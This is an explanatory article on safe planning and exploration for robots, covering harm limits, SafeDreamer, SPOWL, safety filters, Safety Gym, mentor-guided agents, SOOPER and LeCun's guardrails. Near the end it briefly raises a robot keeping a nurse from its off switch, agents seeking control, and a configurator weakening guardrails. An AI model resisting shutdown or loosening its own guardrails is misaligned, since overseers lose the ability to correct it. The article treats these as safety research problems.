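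Before each move, the agent runs the usual cross-entropy loop, with 500 candidate plans of eight actions each and up to eight rounds of sampling. The harm limit changes what happens within a round:

1. Run every plan through every network in the ensemble.
2. Estimate the plan's benefit as the average reward across the networks, and its harm as the worst case, so that a step counts as a violation if any network predicts one.
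3. Discard the plans that break the limit.
4. Refit the distribution to the 12 most rewarding plans that remain, or to all of them if there are fewer than 12.

Subtracting a large penalty ranks harmful plans last but, unlike discarding them, can leave them in the set the agent uses to refit the distribution. Suppose only four of the 500 plans are safe. A planner with a penalty still averages the top 12 plans, eight of which are unsafe, so the next samples shift towards unsafe plans. A planner that discards refits to the four safe plans alone. Liu and colleagues counted violations in the first 10,000 steps of training on four simulated navigation tasks. The discarding planner had between 7 and 231 per task, and the same planner with a penalty had between 104 and 746. The discarding planner earned slightly less reward.

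### When no sampled plan is permitted

If every sampled plan breaks the harm limit, the agent has no acceptable plans to refit its sampling distribution to. Wen and Topcu solve this by ranking samples by harm alone until enough of them meet the limit, then by benefit. In their navigation tests, this method found policies within the limit every time, even when the search started from policies that broke it. Another well-known method needed far more samples or never found a policy within the limit.

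Liu and colleagues do the same with plans. When step 3 leaves no plans, the agent keeps the 12 plans with the lowest predicted harm and continues the search around them. When the search ends, the agent acts even if it has not found a permitted plan. The limit in such a planner is therefore a strong preference, and the agent can carry out a plan that it predicts will exceed the limit.

A designer may want the robot to do something else when the permitted set is empty. In their survey, Wang and colleagues suggest making smaller movements, looking at the scene again or handing over to a fallback controller. The set may also be empty only because the search missed the safe plans. Adding a plan such as Wait to every batch of samples guards against this, provided that waiting is safe.

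### SafeDreamer and SPOWL

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) extends constrained planning to simulated robots that see only camera images. Its world model compresses each image into an internal state and uses that state to predict later states, rewards and costs. To speed up the search, the planner takes some candidate plans from a policy trained only to maximize reward. The cost limit applies to a whole run, so the planner scales up the predicted cost of each short plan before comparing it with the limit. For example, a cost of 0.3 over 15 steps becomes 20 over a run of 1,000 steps.

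If enough plans stay below the limit, one version of the planner keeps those with the highest reward. Another keeps those with the highest reward minus a weighted cost, where the weight adjusts like a Lagrange multiplier, so it uses both a harm limit and a harm weight. Both versions then draw an action from the final distribution without checking it again. This could cause harm when the permitted plans differ. For example, if half of them pass a patient on the left and half on the right, their average path hits the patient.

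Huang and colleagues tested SafeDreamer on Safety-Gymnasium, a standard benchmark in which simulated robots reach targets, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding hazards. On five image-based tasks, a variant that uses the world model only to train a policy, and does no planning before it acts, incurred 94.3% lower safety penalties than an earlier world-model method, at a similar reward. Variants that planned earned more reward where obstacles moved. In a box-pushing task, however, the trained policy found the best technique, wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box, which the planning variants had difficulty finding.

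Latyshev and colleagues found that a fixed limit works badly with learned estimates. When they set it too low, the robot stopped exploring and learned almost nothing, and as they raised it, violations increased steeply. A limit on each plan also only loosely restricts violations over the whole run. Their planner, SPOWL, looks three steps ahead, so with a limit of one violation per plan, a robot could commit about 70 in a run of 200 steps.

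SPOWL therefore derives its limit from a policy that it trains to be safe. It averages the predicted harm and reward of the plans this policy proposes, and permits only plans that do at least as well on both. If no plan qualifies, it falls back on the policy's own plans. Before acting, it compares the first action of the chosen plan with the policy's action, and uses the plan only if its action is predicted to be no more harmful and at least as rewarding. Because the limit is relative to the policy, it tightens as the policy becomes safer, but the plans that qualify are dangerous while the policy is still dangerous.

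The table gives the average reward and safety cost per run after 5 million steps of training. TD-MPC2 is a world-model planner that ignores safety.

| Task | SPOWL: reward / cost | TD-MPC2: reward / cost | SafeDreamer: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Same, more obstacles | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 | 5.2 / 0 |
| Simple robot, push a box | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 | 12.5 / 7.3 |
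| Simple robot, press buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Dog-like robot, reach goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 | 1.1 / 0 |
| Ant-like robot, reach goals | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 |

Safety limits reduce SPOWL's reward by 2% on the easiest task, by half when there are more obstacles, and by 70% on the button task. SafeDreamer's harm scores of zero are less impressive than they look, because the robot hardly did anything on most of those tasks. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to SafeDreamer. Latyshev and colleagues gave every method sensor readings instead of images, and on the ant task SafeDreamer could not start collecting data because it needs runs longer than 16 steps.

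### Five kinds of limit

All these planners compare an estimate of total harm with a limit, but designers can limit other features of a plan's possible harms. Wang and colleagues distinguish five kinds of limit. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of no harm, an 8% chance of a harm of 5 and a 2% chance of a harm of 30.

| Kind of limit | Figure for this plan | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.08 × 5 + 0.02 × 30 = 1 | The cost estimate, including the rare cases |
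| Chance of a harm above 10 | 2% | The probabilities of rare events |
| Tail risk: average harm in the worst 5% of cases | (0.02 × 30 + 0.03 × 5) / 0.05 = 15 | The probabilities and sizes of the rarest harms |
| Robust: highest average harm under any plausible model | Depends on the models | The range of models, which must include the truth |
| Safe set: never leave the states from which the agent can stay safe | Yes or no | The map of safe states and the bound on disturbances |

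The plan just meets an average limit of 1. It also meets a chance limit that allows a 5% probability of a harm above 10, but it fails a tail limit of 10. If the worst harm were 300 instead of 30, the probability of a harm above 10 would still be 2%, while the average would rise to 6.4 and the tail figure to 123. A chance limit therefore suits harms that are about equally bad, such as low-speed collisions, and works poorly where a few outcomes are far worse than the rest.

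Rare harms are also the hardest to estimate. If the robot simulates this plan 100 times, there is a 13% chance that the harm of 30 never appears. In that case, the tail figure cannot exceed 5, and the plan passes. More simulations would fix this sampling problem, but they can't correct a world model that gives the outcome the wrong probability. Wang and colleagues note that a model's probabilities can be accurate overall but wrong in the rare situations that matter for safety.

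A robust limit accounts for the model's errors. If the designers know only that the probability of the worst outcome lies between 1% and 4%, they have to assume 4%. The plan's average harm is then 1.6, which exceeds the limit of 1. A wider range makes the limit more trustworthy but rules out more plans.

A safe set concerns where the robot could end up. For the hospital robot, it might contain every combination of position and speed from which the robot can stop before the next doorway. Calculating the set exactly can take too much computation. *LS3* (2021) instead uses a learned classifier to recognise safe states, and gives a large negative reward to plans that leave them. It also adjusts the classifier's confidence threshold during the search, depending on whether at least one plan meets it. This keeps the robot moving, but because the threshold depends on the available plans, it no longer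 guarantees a fixed level of safety.

### Why searching harder can make things worse

Suppose the search proposes 100 plans that would each do 3 units of harm, and the robot's estimate for each plan has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan that looks safest will have an estimated harm of about 0.5 on average, rather than 3. With 10 plans, the average is about 1.5, and with 1,000 it is slightly below zero.

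A harm limit does not stop this. The robot has a 2.3% chance of underestimating a particular plan's harm by enough to put it under a limit of 1. With 10 such plans, there is a 21% chance that at least one gets through, and with 100 plans the chance is 90%. When no plan is permitted, the usual fallback is to choose the plan with the lowest predicted harm, which is the one whose harm the robot has underestimated most.

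In practice, plans differ in their true harm, so searching does some good. If the true harms also vary around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, the safest-looking of 100 plans has an estimated harm of about −0.5 and a true harm of 1.2. The robot has found a better plan than average, but half of the apparent improvement is error. A larger search still helps in this example, but it does damage when the errors are larger for some plans than for others. A learned model is usually less accurate far from its training data, so the largest underestimates lie among unfamiliar plans, and each refit can move the search further towards them.

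Several papers from November 2026 measured this effect on plans' success at reaching their goals, but not on harm. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) compares misleading plans to the altered images that fool a classifier. It tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. The model's confidence rose while the plans got worse.

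*Search or Scoring?* (2026) tests whether more search will help by using the planner's own cost function to score a sequence of actions known to work. If this known solution scores better than anything the planner found, the planner should search more. On a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, it never did, so the scoring was at fault and a larger search would only have exploited its errors further.

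In *CriticJEPA* (2026), the planner repeatedly adjusts each plan in the direction that the world model predicts will improve the result. Over 90 such steps, in 720 situations in a maze, the predicted result kept improving but the real one mostly did not. The paper concludes that a model can be good at comparing given plans without being good at guiding a search.

The strength of this effect varies. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared planners on a safety task and found that all of them overestimated their future reward, by between 2 and 2.6. A planner that used only the model's gradients overestimated slightly more than the others when it looked 20 or 30 steps ahead. One that combined gradients with sampling showed no sign of exploiting the model more than sampling alone did. Much of the overestimation probably came from the estimate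 of later rewards, which the training method deliberately biases upward. Harm estimates may be more vulnerable than reward estimates, because a robot that avoids harm has few examples of it to learn from.

### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to average the predictions of several models. If five models make independent errors, averaging them reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.45. The lowest predicted harm among the 100 plans then rises from 0.5 to 1.9, which is above the limit of 1. But models trained on the same data tend to make the same errors. If that data contains no examples of a patient stepping out of a doorway, all five may predict that the corridor is safe.

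A planner can also use the highest estimate in the ensemble, as Liu and colleagues do. Latyshev and colleagues tested this for estimates of long-term cost. When they trained these on the ensemble's maximum, the estimates of harm were too high and the robot performed worse. Training on the minimum led to dangerous violations, and training on the average worked best. In a separate test, using the maximum to train the safe policy generally reduced violations, but on two tasks it lowered the reward without making the robot safer.

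Pessimism can also mean adding a margin for uncertainty to each harm estimate. In the example, adding 2.5 to every estimate would bring the safest-looking plan up to its true harm of 3. But it would also raise the estimate for Careful from its true harm of 1 to 3.5, so the robot would reject Careful and lose the benefit of 4. A margin that depends on how uncertain each prediction is loses less benefit, because it adds little to the estimates for plans the robot knows well.

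Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that such a charge can make a limit reliable. If the charge is at least as large as the effect of the model's error, any policy that meets the limit in the model also meets it in reality, on average over runs. For a world with a finite number of states, they give a formula for the uncertainty after *n* tries of an action in a state:

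u = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4|S||A| / δ) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With 64 states, four actions and δ = 0.05, *u* is 0.89 after 100 tries and falls to 0.1 only after about 8,000. The agent would need that many tries of every action in every state. Ma and colleagues admit that the resulting limit may leave no permitted policy at all.

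In practice, they multiply a simpler measure of uncertainty by a factor κ. After each run, κ rises if the measured cost was above the limit and falls if it was below. Adjusting κ this way loses the guarantee, since κ rises only after the agent has gone over the limit, but it worked better than any fixed value they tried. With κ fixed at 10, agents failed to learn either of the two larger tasks, which involved a running robot and a racing car.

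Planners can also adjust the length of their plans to the reliability of their predictions. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, shorten the imagined future when their ensemble's predictions are uncertain and lengthen it when they are more certain. Short plans have a drawback even when the predictions are accurate. Huang and colleagues tested a planner that used a perfect simulator in place of a learned model, and it struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it had no estimate of the harm beyond its horizon. SafeDreamer and SPOWL add such an estimate, but it is also learned and can be wrong.

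### Filters after the planner

Designers can also check the chosen action just before the robot carries it out. A shield blocks an unsafe command or replaces it with a safe one. One kind lets a command through only if the robot would still have a workable backup plan afterwards, such as braking to a stop. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies a safety condition.

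Many filters get this condition from a barrier function, a number *h* that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot that moves in steps, a common form of the condition is

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) × h(current state)

with α between 0 and 1. Suppose the hospital robot has to stay at least 1 metre from a patient, and *h* is its distance from her minus 1. It is 3 metres away, so *h* = 2. With α = 0.2, *h* may fall to 1.6 at most, so the robot may move 0.4 metres closer. If the planner asks for a full metre, the filter cuts the command to 0.4. The next step can be 0.32 metres and the one after that 0.26, so the robot slows down as it approaches and never crosses the line.

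This guarantee assumes that the patient stands still. If she walks towards the robot at half a metre per step, *h* drops to 1.5 even if the robot stops, so the robot has to back away by 0.1 metres. With a wall behind it, no command meets the condition. The filter also needs accurate measurements. If the sensor overestimates the distance by a metre, the robot can touch her while *h* still reads zero. The filter prevents only the kind of harm that *h* describes, so this one would not stop the robot from startling her with an alarm.

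Filters must also correctly predict what each command will do, and compute the answer in time. Hu and colleagues point out that barrier methods rely heavily on accurate models, which are difficult to build for complex traffic. Their own system treats other vehicles as closer than they are when the world model is uncertain. This widens the safety margin, but the car has to leave larger gaps. A filter that intervenes too often can leave the robot standing in the corridor, losing the same benefit that an overly pessimistic planner would.

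A filter with its own sensors and model has one advantage over the planner because it judges a single plan, which the planner did not select for looking good to the filter. If the filter's errors are independent of the planner's and equally large, a plan with a true harm of 3 passes the filter's limit of 1 only 2.3% of the time, whereas at least one of 100 such plans has a 90% chance of passing the planner's. Wang and colleagues warn against letting the two share a camera, map or internal state, because the same fault can then make both fail. In the extreme case, a filter that repeats the planner's estimate approves every plan the search has found whose harm the planner underestimated.

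## Learning what is harmful without causing it

A learned harm limit depends on examples of harm. If nobody has told the hospital robot how close it can pass to a patient with a walking frame, it may learn this by knocking a patient over. Safe exploration means learning by trial without causing unacceptable harm in the process.

An agent can do harm both while it learns and afterwards, when it follows its finished policy. Suppose a robot trained with a reckless method bumps 500 patients during training and none afterwards, while a robot trained with a gentle method bumps five during training and then one a month. The gentle method causes less total harm for the first 41 years if one robot runs the finished policy, but only for about two weeks if 1,000 robots do. In both cases, the reckless method scores better on a test of the finished policies, because the test doesn't count the patients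 bumped during training.

### Safety Gym and the cost of practice

In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed a standard way to study harm during learning. They argued that designers should keep safety costs separate from the task reward and set limits on them, as in a constrained Markov decision process. A fixed weight on harm may eventually produce a safe policy, but it does not limit the harm done while the agent learns. Separate costs are also easier to reuse, because a cost for hitting people applies whatever a robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product is little help with assembling another.

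The Safety Gym benchmark is the predecessor of the Safety-Gymnasium tasks used to test SafeDreamer. Its hazards include fragile vases and moving objects, and it normally assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe step. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route.

Ray and colleagues measured harm during learning by the cost rate, the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. They set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, or a cost rate of 0.025. They trained the two simpler robots for 10 million steps each, so a run could include 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the limit on average.

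The table gives averages over the 18 tasks with hazards, relative to PPO. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore safety costs. The "adjustable weight" versions use a Lagrange multiplier, and CPO calculates a new penalty at every update.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
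| PPO, adjustable weight | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO, adjustable weight | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The adjustable weights brought the final policies close to the limit and cut harm during training by about three quarters, but they also eliminated most of the reward. With the four-legged robot, the safe versions received almost no reward, although PPO and TRPO had learned to walk well. Ray and colleagues point out that algorithms like these, which learn without a world model or a memory of past trials, have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

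They also concede that the cost rate has flaws. Averaging over a long run can hide a dangerous start, and a run that swings between safe and very unsafe episodes can have the same rate as a steady one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, add that the rate ignores how unsafe steps are spread within an episode. An agent that briefly crosses the edge of a forbidden zone several times learns where the edge is. It learns less if it spends the same number of steps deep inside the zone, and Eckel and colleagues consider that long violation more harmful.

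The alternative measure finds the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each episode and divides it by the episode's length. It then takes the highest figure in each batch of episodes and averages the worst of these over a third of the training run. In the hardest version of a simple navigation task, CPO and an algorithm called WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO scored 0.20 on the new measure and WCSAC 0.50, so WCSAC's worst violations lasted about half an episode. The finished policies ranked the other way round, with average costs of 8.28 for CPO and 0.01 for WCSAC against a limit of 5.

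The new measure can mislead too. One algorithm got the lowest scores late in training by driving straight through the forbidden zone on the shortest path, which kept each violation short. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measure alongside the average cost. The measure also counts steps rather than injuries, so a long, gentle contact scores worse than a single violent collision.

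### Why some agents have to try everything

Better algorithms can reduce the harm done during learning, but some goals for a learning agent make disaster almost inevitable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents with a guarantee called asymptotic optimality. In its strong form, this means that in any computable environment, the agent's expected return eventually approaches the best it could get from its current position. Even a wrecked agent meets this guarantee if no action can improve its situation.

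Suppose the hospital robot has this guarantee and passes a steep ramp every day. It has driven down the ramp at full speed ten times without any benefit. In one possible world, the eleventh attempt brings the maximum reward forever. That world is consistent with everything the robot has observed, and the guarantee covers it however unlikely it is, so the robot can't permanently rule out an eleventh attempt. The same argument then applies to the twelfth.

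Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent tries every computable plan infinitely often in every recognisable kind of situation that keeps recurring. If each run down the ramp has a 1% chance of wrecking the robot, the robot has a 37% chance of surviving 100 runs and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. More generally, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities that have at least some fixed chance of causing it (Theorem 1). If that event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem applies equally to the robot injuring a patient.

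The proof assumes that the agent can't already get close to the maximum reward forever, because an agent that could would have nothing to gain from another attempt. A weaker guarantee, under which the agent only has to approach the optimum on average over time, leads to nearly the same result.

The theorem does not apply to every learner, because designers can require less of an agent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses at each step between a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a gamble. The gamble gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or else always gives 0. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the gamble will always give 0 and a 25% belief that it gives 1 from the start. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the gamble once at the first step is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes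 about 99% sure that the gamble will always give 0. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss large rewards as a result, but it no longer takes risks for a tiny chance of getting them.

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can always return to any state it has left, so no mistake is permanent. Cohen and colleagues compare this to the way parents arrange a child's surroundings so that a fall may break an arm but not a neck. The assumption fails in a hospital corridor, where an agent's mistake could permanently injure a patient.

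### Asking a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. Mentee is more likely to let the mentor choose the next action when it expects to learn more from watching. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action it currently estimates to be best. In a grid world where each square had a 20% chance of holding a permanent trap, the mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred on about 7% of steps and earned more than the mentor. It also beat three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

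Mentee explores safely, but it can still cause a disaster when it acts on its own mistaken beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, deal with this by making the agent plan for the worst. At every step, the agent

1. ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%,
2. finds the policy with the best worst-case return among those models,
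3. draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn, and
4. defers to the mentor if that figure exceeds its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its probability of asking for help falls to zero. It can also do better. For example, if the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions worth 1 and 0.5, the agent learns to favour the better one.

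The safety result covers events that have never happened before. For each such event, there is a model that matches the true world until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. No observation made before the event can rule this model out. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, so the agent gives any plan that causes the event a worst-case value of zero. It then chooses something else or asks the mentor. The proof about trying everything uses similar reasoning, but with a possible paradise that attracts the agent instead of a possible catastrophe that deters it.

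The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

(1 − β) / w

where *w* is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start (Theorem 11). Nobody has to define the event or even know about it. It only has to be simple enough for the agent's models to detect.

This protection requires β to be very close to 1 when *w* is small. If *w* is one in a million, β has to be 0.99999999 to bring the bound down to 1%. At β = 0.95 the bound is 50,000, which guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act for a while first can help, because observation raises the probabilities of both the true world and its twin. The agent is also impractical to compute unless its models are very simple, and Cohen and Hutter prove that it matches the mentor only in the limit, without bounding how long that takes. The agent avoids useful novelties as well as harmful ones. The guarantee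 also covers an event only until it first occurs, so if the mentor once bumps a patient while steering the robot, the guarantee no longer covers bumping patients.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how often an agent needs to ask a mentor for help. They calculate the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe by multiplying the chances for each round, so a 99.9% chance per round leaves a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 rounds. They prove that, in general, an algorithm either asks constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour belongs to a class that is learnable by ordinary standards, the agent can ask less and less often and still become nearly as safe as the mentor.

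In ordinary learning theory, the total number of mistakes can keep growing as long as the average per step shrinks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) is stricter about irreversible damage and requires the agent's total damage beyond the mentor's to approach zero as the task gets longer.

### Starting from a safe policy

A mentor has to be available while the agent works. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mentor with a cautious starting policy that the agent can fall back on at any time. The method, SOOPER, gets this policy from a simulator or recorded data. The policy can be slow and inefficient, but it has to stay within the harm limit in every world the designers consider plausible.

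While the agent acts in the real world, SOOPER keeps a running total of the harm so far. Before each new action, it estimates the harm that would follow if the agent took the action and then switched to the starting policy. It calculates this estimate with a learned model, and adds a charge at every step for the model's uncertainty:

estimate = expected discounted total of (cost + λ × uncertainty)

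The agent takes the new action only if

harm so far + γᵗ × estimate < *d*

where *t* is the current step, γ the discount factor and *d* the harm limit. Otherwise it hands over to the starting policy, which stays in control for the rest of the run.

Suppose the hospital robot has a harm limit of 1 and has already done 0.3 units of harm. It considers a shortcut with an expected harm of 0.4, including the retreat. If the robot knows the shortcut well and adds 0.2 for uncertainty, the total (ignoring discounting) is 0.9, so it may take the shortcut. If the shortcut runs through an unfamiliar corridor and the robot adds 0.5, the total is 1.2, so the robot switches to the starting policy.

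The agent also practises inside its learned model, where mistakes hurt nobody. An imagined run ends when the starting policy would have taken over, with a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what that policy would go on to earn. The agent therefore learns to avoid triggering the starting policy when it can earn more without it. During this practice, uncertainty adds to the reward, which encourages the agent to visit places it doesn't know. In reality, the same uncertainty restricts where the agent can go, so more of the world becomes available as the agent collects data and the uncertainty shrinks.

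Wendl and colleagues prove two results. With high probability, every policy the agent uses during learning stays within the limit (Theorem 1). The total reward it gives up compared with the best safe policy also grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode tends to zero (Theorem 2). The proofs assume that

- random disturbances follow a bell curve,
- small changes in the state or action have only limited effects, with known bounds,
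- the true dynamics are regular enough to learn from limited data,
- the model's stated uncertainty really does cover its errors, and
- the starting policy is safe.

The limit applies to expected harm, so a single run can still exceed it. The proofs also assume that the agent is reset to a new starting point after each episode, which is easy with a toy car but not with hospital patients. In the experiments, SOOPER measures uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks. This measure misses any error that the networks share, so the theorem does not fully cover the system that Wendl and colleagues tested.

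Even so, SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from the physics its starting policy had trained on. It earned at least as much reward as the other methods that stayed within the limit. It also tolerated random disturbances of up to 0.25 to controls that range from −1 to 1, although the starting policy had never experienced them.

The hardest test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres while choosing its controls 60 times a second. SOOPER started with a policy trained in a simulator and, in five repetitions, roughly doubled its reward while keeping the measured harm within the limit. In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues instead trained the starting policy on 25,000 recorded steps, about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved without exceeding the limit.

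The starting policy helps the agent learn, as well as serving as an emergency brake. In one simulated task, the agent had to find a goal half as wide as the one used to train the starting policy. An agent that began with the same policy but could only brake in an emergency also stayed within the limit, but it learned more slowly. Agents that learned their own policy from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes, including one that had the full starting policy as a fallback.

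### Simulators and human vetoes

Learning entirely in a simulator avoids real accidents, and most successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019 came from this approach. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to be inadequate where agents deal with people, because human behaviour is hard to simulate. For example, a robot trained on simulated patients may not learn how a real patient reacts to an alarm. SOOPER also relies on simulators, but only to produce a cautious policy, which does not have to perform well. For most of the simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained that policy across many variations of the physics and added a penalty wherever the variations led to different predictions. The resulting policy is safe only if the real physics lies within the range they covered.

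A human supervisor could instead watch the agent learn and veto dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues think this is better than their own agent when the supervisor can recognise risky actions as they arise, because it interferes so little with the agent's work. But people avoid many dangers without recognising them. A nurse steering the robot would never park three trolleys so that together they block a fire exit, but might let the robot do it when approving one move at a time. An agent benefits from this caution if it asks what the mentor would do, but not if it asks only for permission. Vetoes also require someone to keep watching, whereas Mentee and the pessimistic agent ask for help less and less often.

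### What the cost signal has to get right

Safety Gym includes a task in which a robot has to reach a goal without entering marked danger zones. The scene also contains a vase, but the task's cost function doesn't penalize hitting it. An agent can therefore hit the vase in every episode and still finish training with a cost rate of zero.

SOOPER has the same limitation. Its main proofs assume the cost function is known. Wendl and colleagues sketch an extension in which the agent also learns the costs and adds a margin for its uncertainty about them. The margin protects against too little data, but not against wrong data. If the sensors record zero cost whenever a patient is frightened, each reading makes the agent more certain that frightening patients is harmless. In the race car experiment, the designers made the cost of hitting a tyre proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so faster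 crashes cost more. That is sensible for tyres, but it would understate the harm to a frail patient, who can break a hip in a slow collision.

Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem, since a badly designed cost function also produces an unsafe agent. They reply that designers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they can learn rewards. The agent's safety then depends on whether those judgements are right.

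The pessimistic agent is a partial exception, because it avoids unprecedented harms that nobody has labelled. It needs a mentor who never causes the harm, rather than a correct cost signal. If the hospital's staff routinely leave trolleys in front of the fire exit, the agent has no reason to avoid blocking it.

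## Who or what judges that a plan is harmful

Every harm score and harm limit depends on a judgement about which predicted futures are harmful. A world model may predict that a patient will step back as the hospital robot passes, but another part of the system must judge whether that is harmful. Designers can write this judgement into a fixed formula, train a model to imitate human judgements, or use a separate predictor to reject plans that are too likely to cause harm.

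| Source of the judgement | What goes in | What comes out | Who can change it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula | Predicted states | A cost | The designers, by rebuilding the agent | It omits harms that nobody can write as a formula |
| Model of human judgements | Predicted states | An estimate of how people would rate them | Whoever supplies the ratings and retrains the model | It rates some harmful plans as harmless, and the planner finds them |
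| Predictor with a veto | A proposed action, the situation and past data | A probability of harm, then a yes or no | Whoever controls its data, training and threshold | It blocks useful plans, or misses harm that its theories do not predict |

### LeCun's fixed guardrails

In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) described an agent with separate modules for perception, prediction, costs and the search for plans. Another module, the configurator, sets up the others for each task.

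The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is a hard-wired formula for the agent's "discomfort" in a given state. The critic is a trainable network that estimates future discomfort, and it learns from a memory of past states and their costs. If the hospital robot's intrinsic cost is high whenever it touches a patient, the critic can learn that approaching a crowded doorway at full speed usually ends in contact. It then assigns a cost to the approach before the robot has touched anyone.

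The agent plans by minimising a task objective, which measures distance from the goal, together with guardrail objectives, which LeCun calls immutable. The guardrails apply to every predicted state, so a collision along the way counts even if it leaves no trace in the final state. The agent can plan for the average outcome or the worst case. It can also plan at several levels, for example by dividing a trip from New York to Paris into smaller steps such as finding a taxi, with guardrails at each level.

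In the lecture, the guardrails are terms in the cost, so they are harm penalties. With the figures in the hospital robot's table and a harm weight of 1, the robot still chooses Fast, because the task outweighs the guardrail even though the guardrail is immutable. LeCun has since written, in a February 2026 post quoted in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), that the system must obey its guardrail constraints "by construction". This stronger requirement would need a harm limit instead of a penalty.

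A fixed formula has the advantage that the agent cannot change it through learning. However, a participant in an online discussion of the design pointed out that the configurator adjusts the cost function from task to task. If the configurator can lower a guardrail's weight, it can reduce the guardrail's influence without changing its formula.

### The missing term for other people's welfare

Designers can write a formula for contact or speed because sensors measure both, but a formula for other people's welfare is much harder to write. In the post mentioned earlier, which calls LeCun's design an unsolved alignment problem, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that LeCun's suggested drives for the intrinsic cost include hunger, pain and curiosity. All three concern the agent itself and can bring it into conflict with people, just as a penalty for damage can make the robot keep a nurse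 away from its off switch.

Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough. Curiosity may be essential for the agent to learn, and even a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell gives an agent reasons to seek control. Treating the agent well would not be enough either. A person without kindness may cooperate while it benefits them and stop when circumstances change, and Byrnes expects the same of an AI system that has no built-in concern for others. LeCun's paper on the architecture covers built-in concern for others only in a few sentence fragments.

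Byrnes thinks a suitable term is possible, because human brains contain something like it. He guesses it would take hundreds or perhaps a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what those lines are. A commenter suggested that GPT-4 had already absorbed some human moral reasoning from text, and that this might offer an indirect way to extract the term. Byrnes replied that he knew of no method for turning films or writings into a plausible version of the brain's intrinsic cost.

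The objection matters less for a machine with few options. A hospital robot that can only drive and stop may be reasonably safe with fixed terms in its objective for contact, speed and blocked exits. An agent that can write software, hire people or invent new devices has far more ways to cause harm, and its designers cannot list them all.

### A fixed formula and a changing representation

LeCun's guardrails judge predicted states, which in his design are lists of numbers whose meaning the world model has learned. Byrnes first assumed that the intrinsic cost would read camera images directly. When a commenter corrected him, he replied that reading the world model's numbers raised another problem, because their meaning can change as the model keeps learning, while the formula that reads them is supposed to stay the same.

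Suppose the seventeenth number in the hospital robot's state tracks the distance to the nearest person, and the guardrail adds a penalty whenever this number drops below 1. After another month of training, the seventeenth number tracks the brightness of the corridor, and several other numbers together encode the distance. Nobody has changed the guardrail's formula, but it now penalises dark corridors instead of closeness to people.

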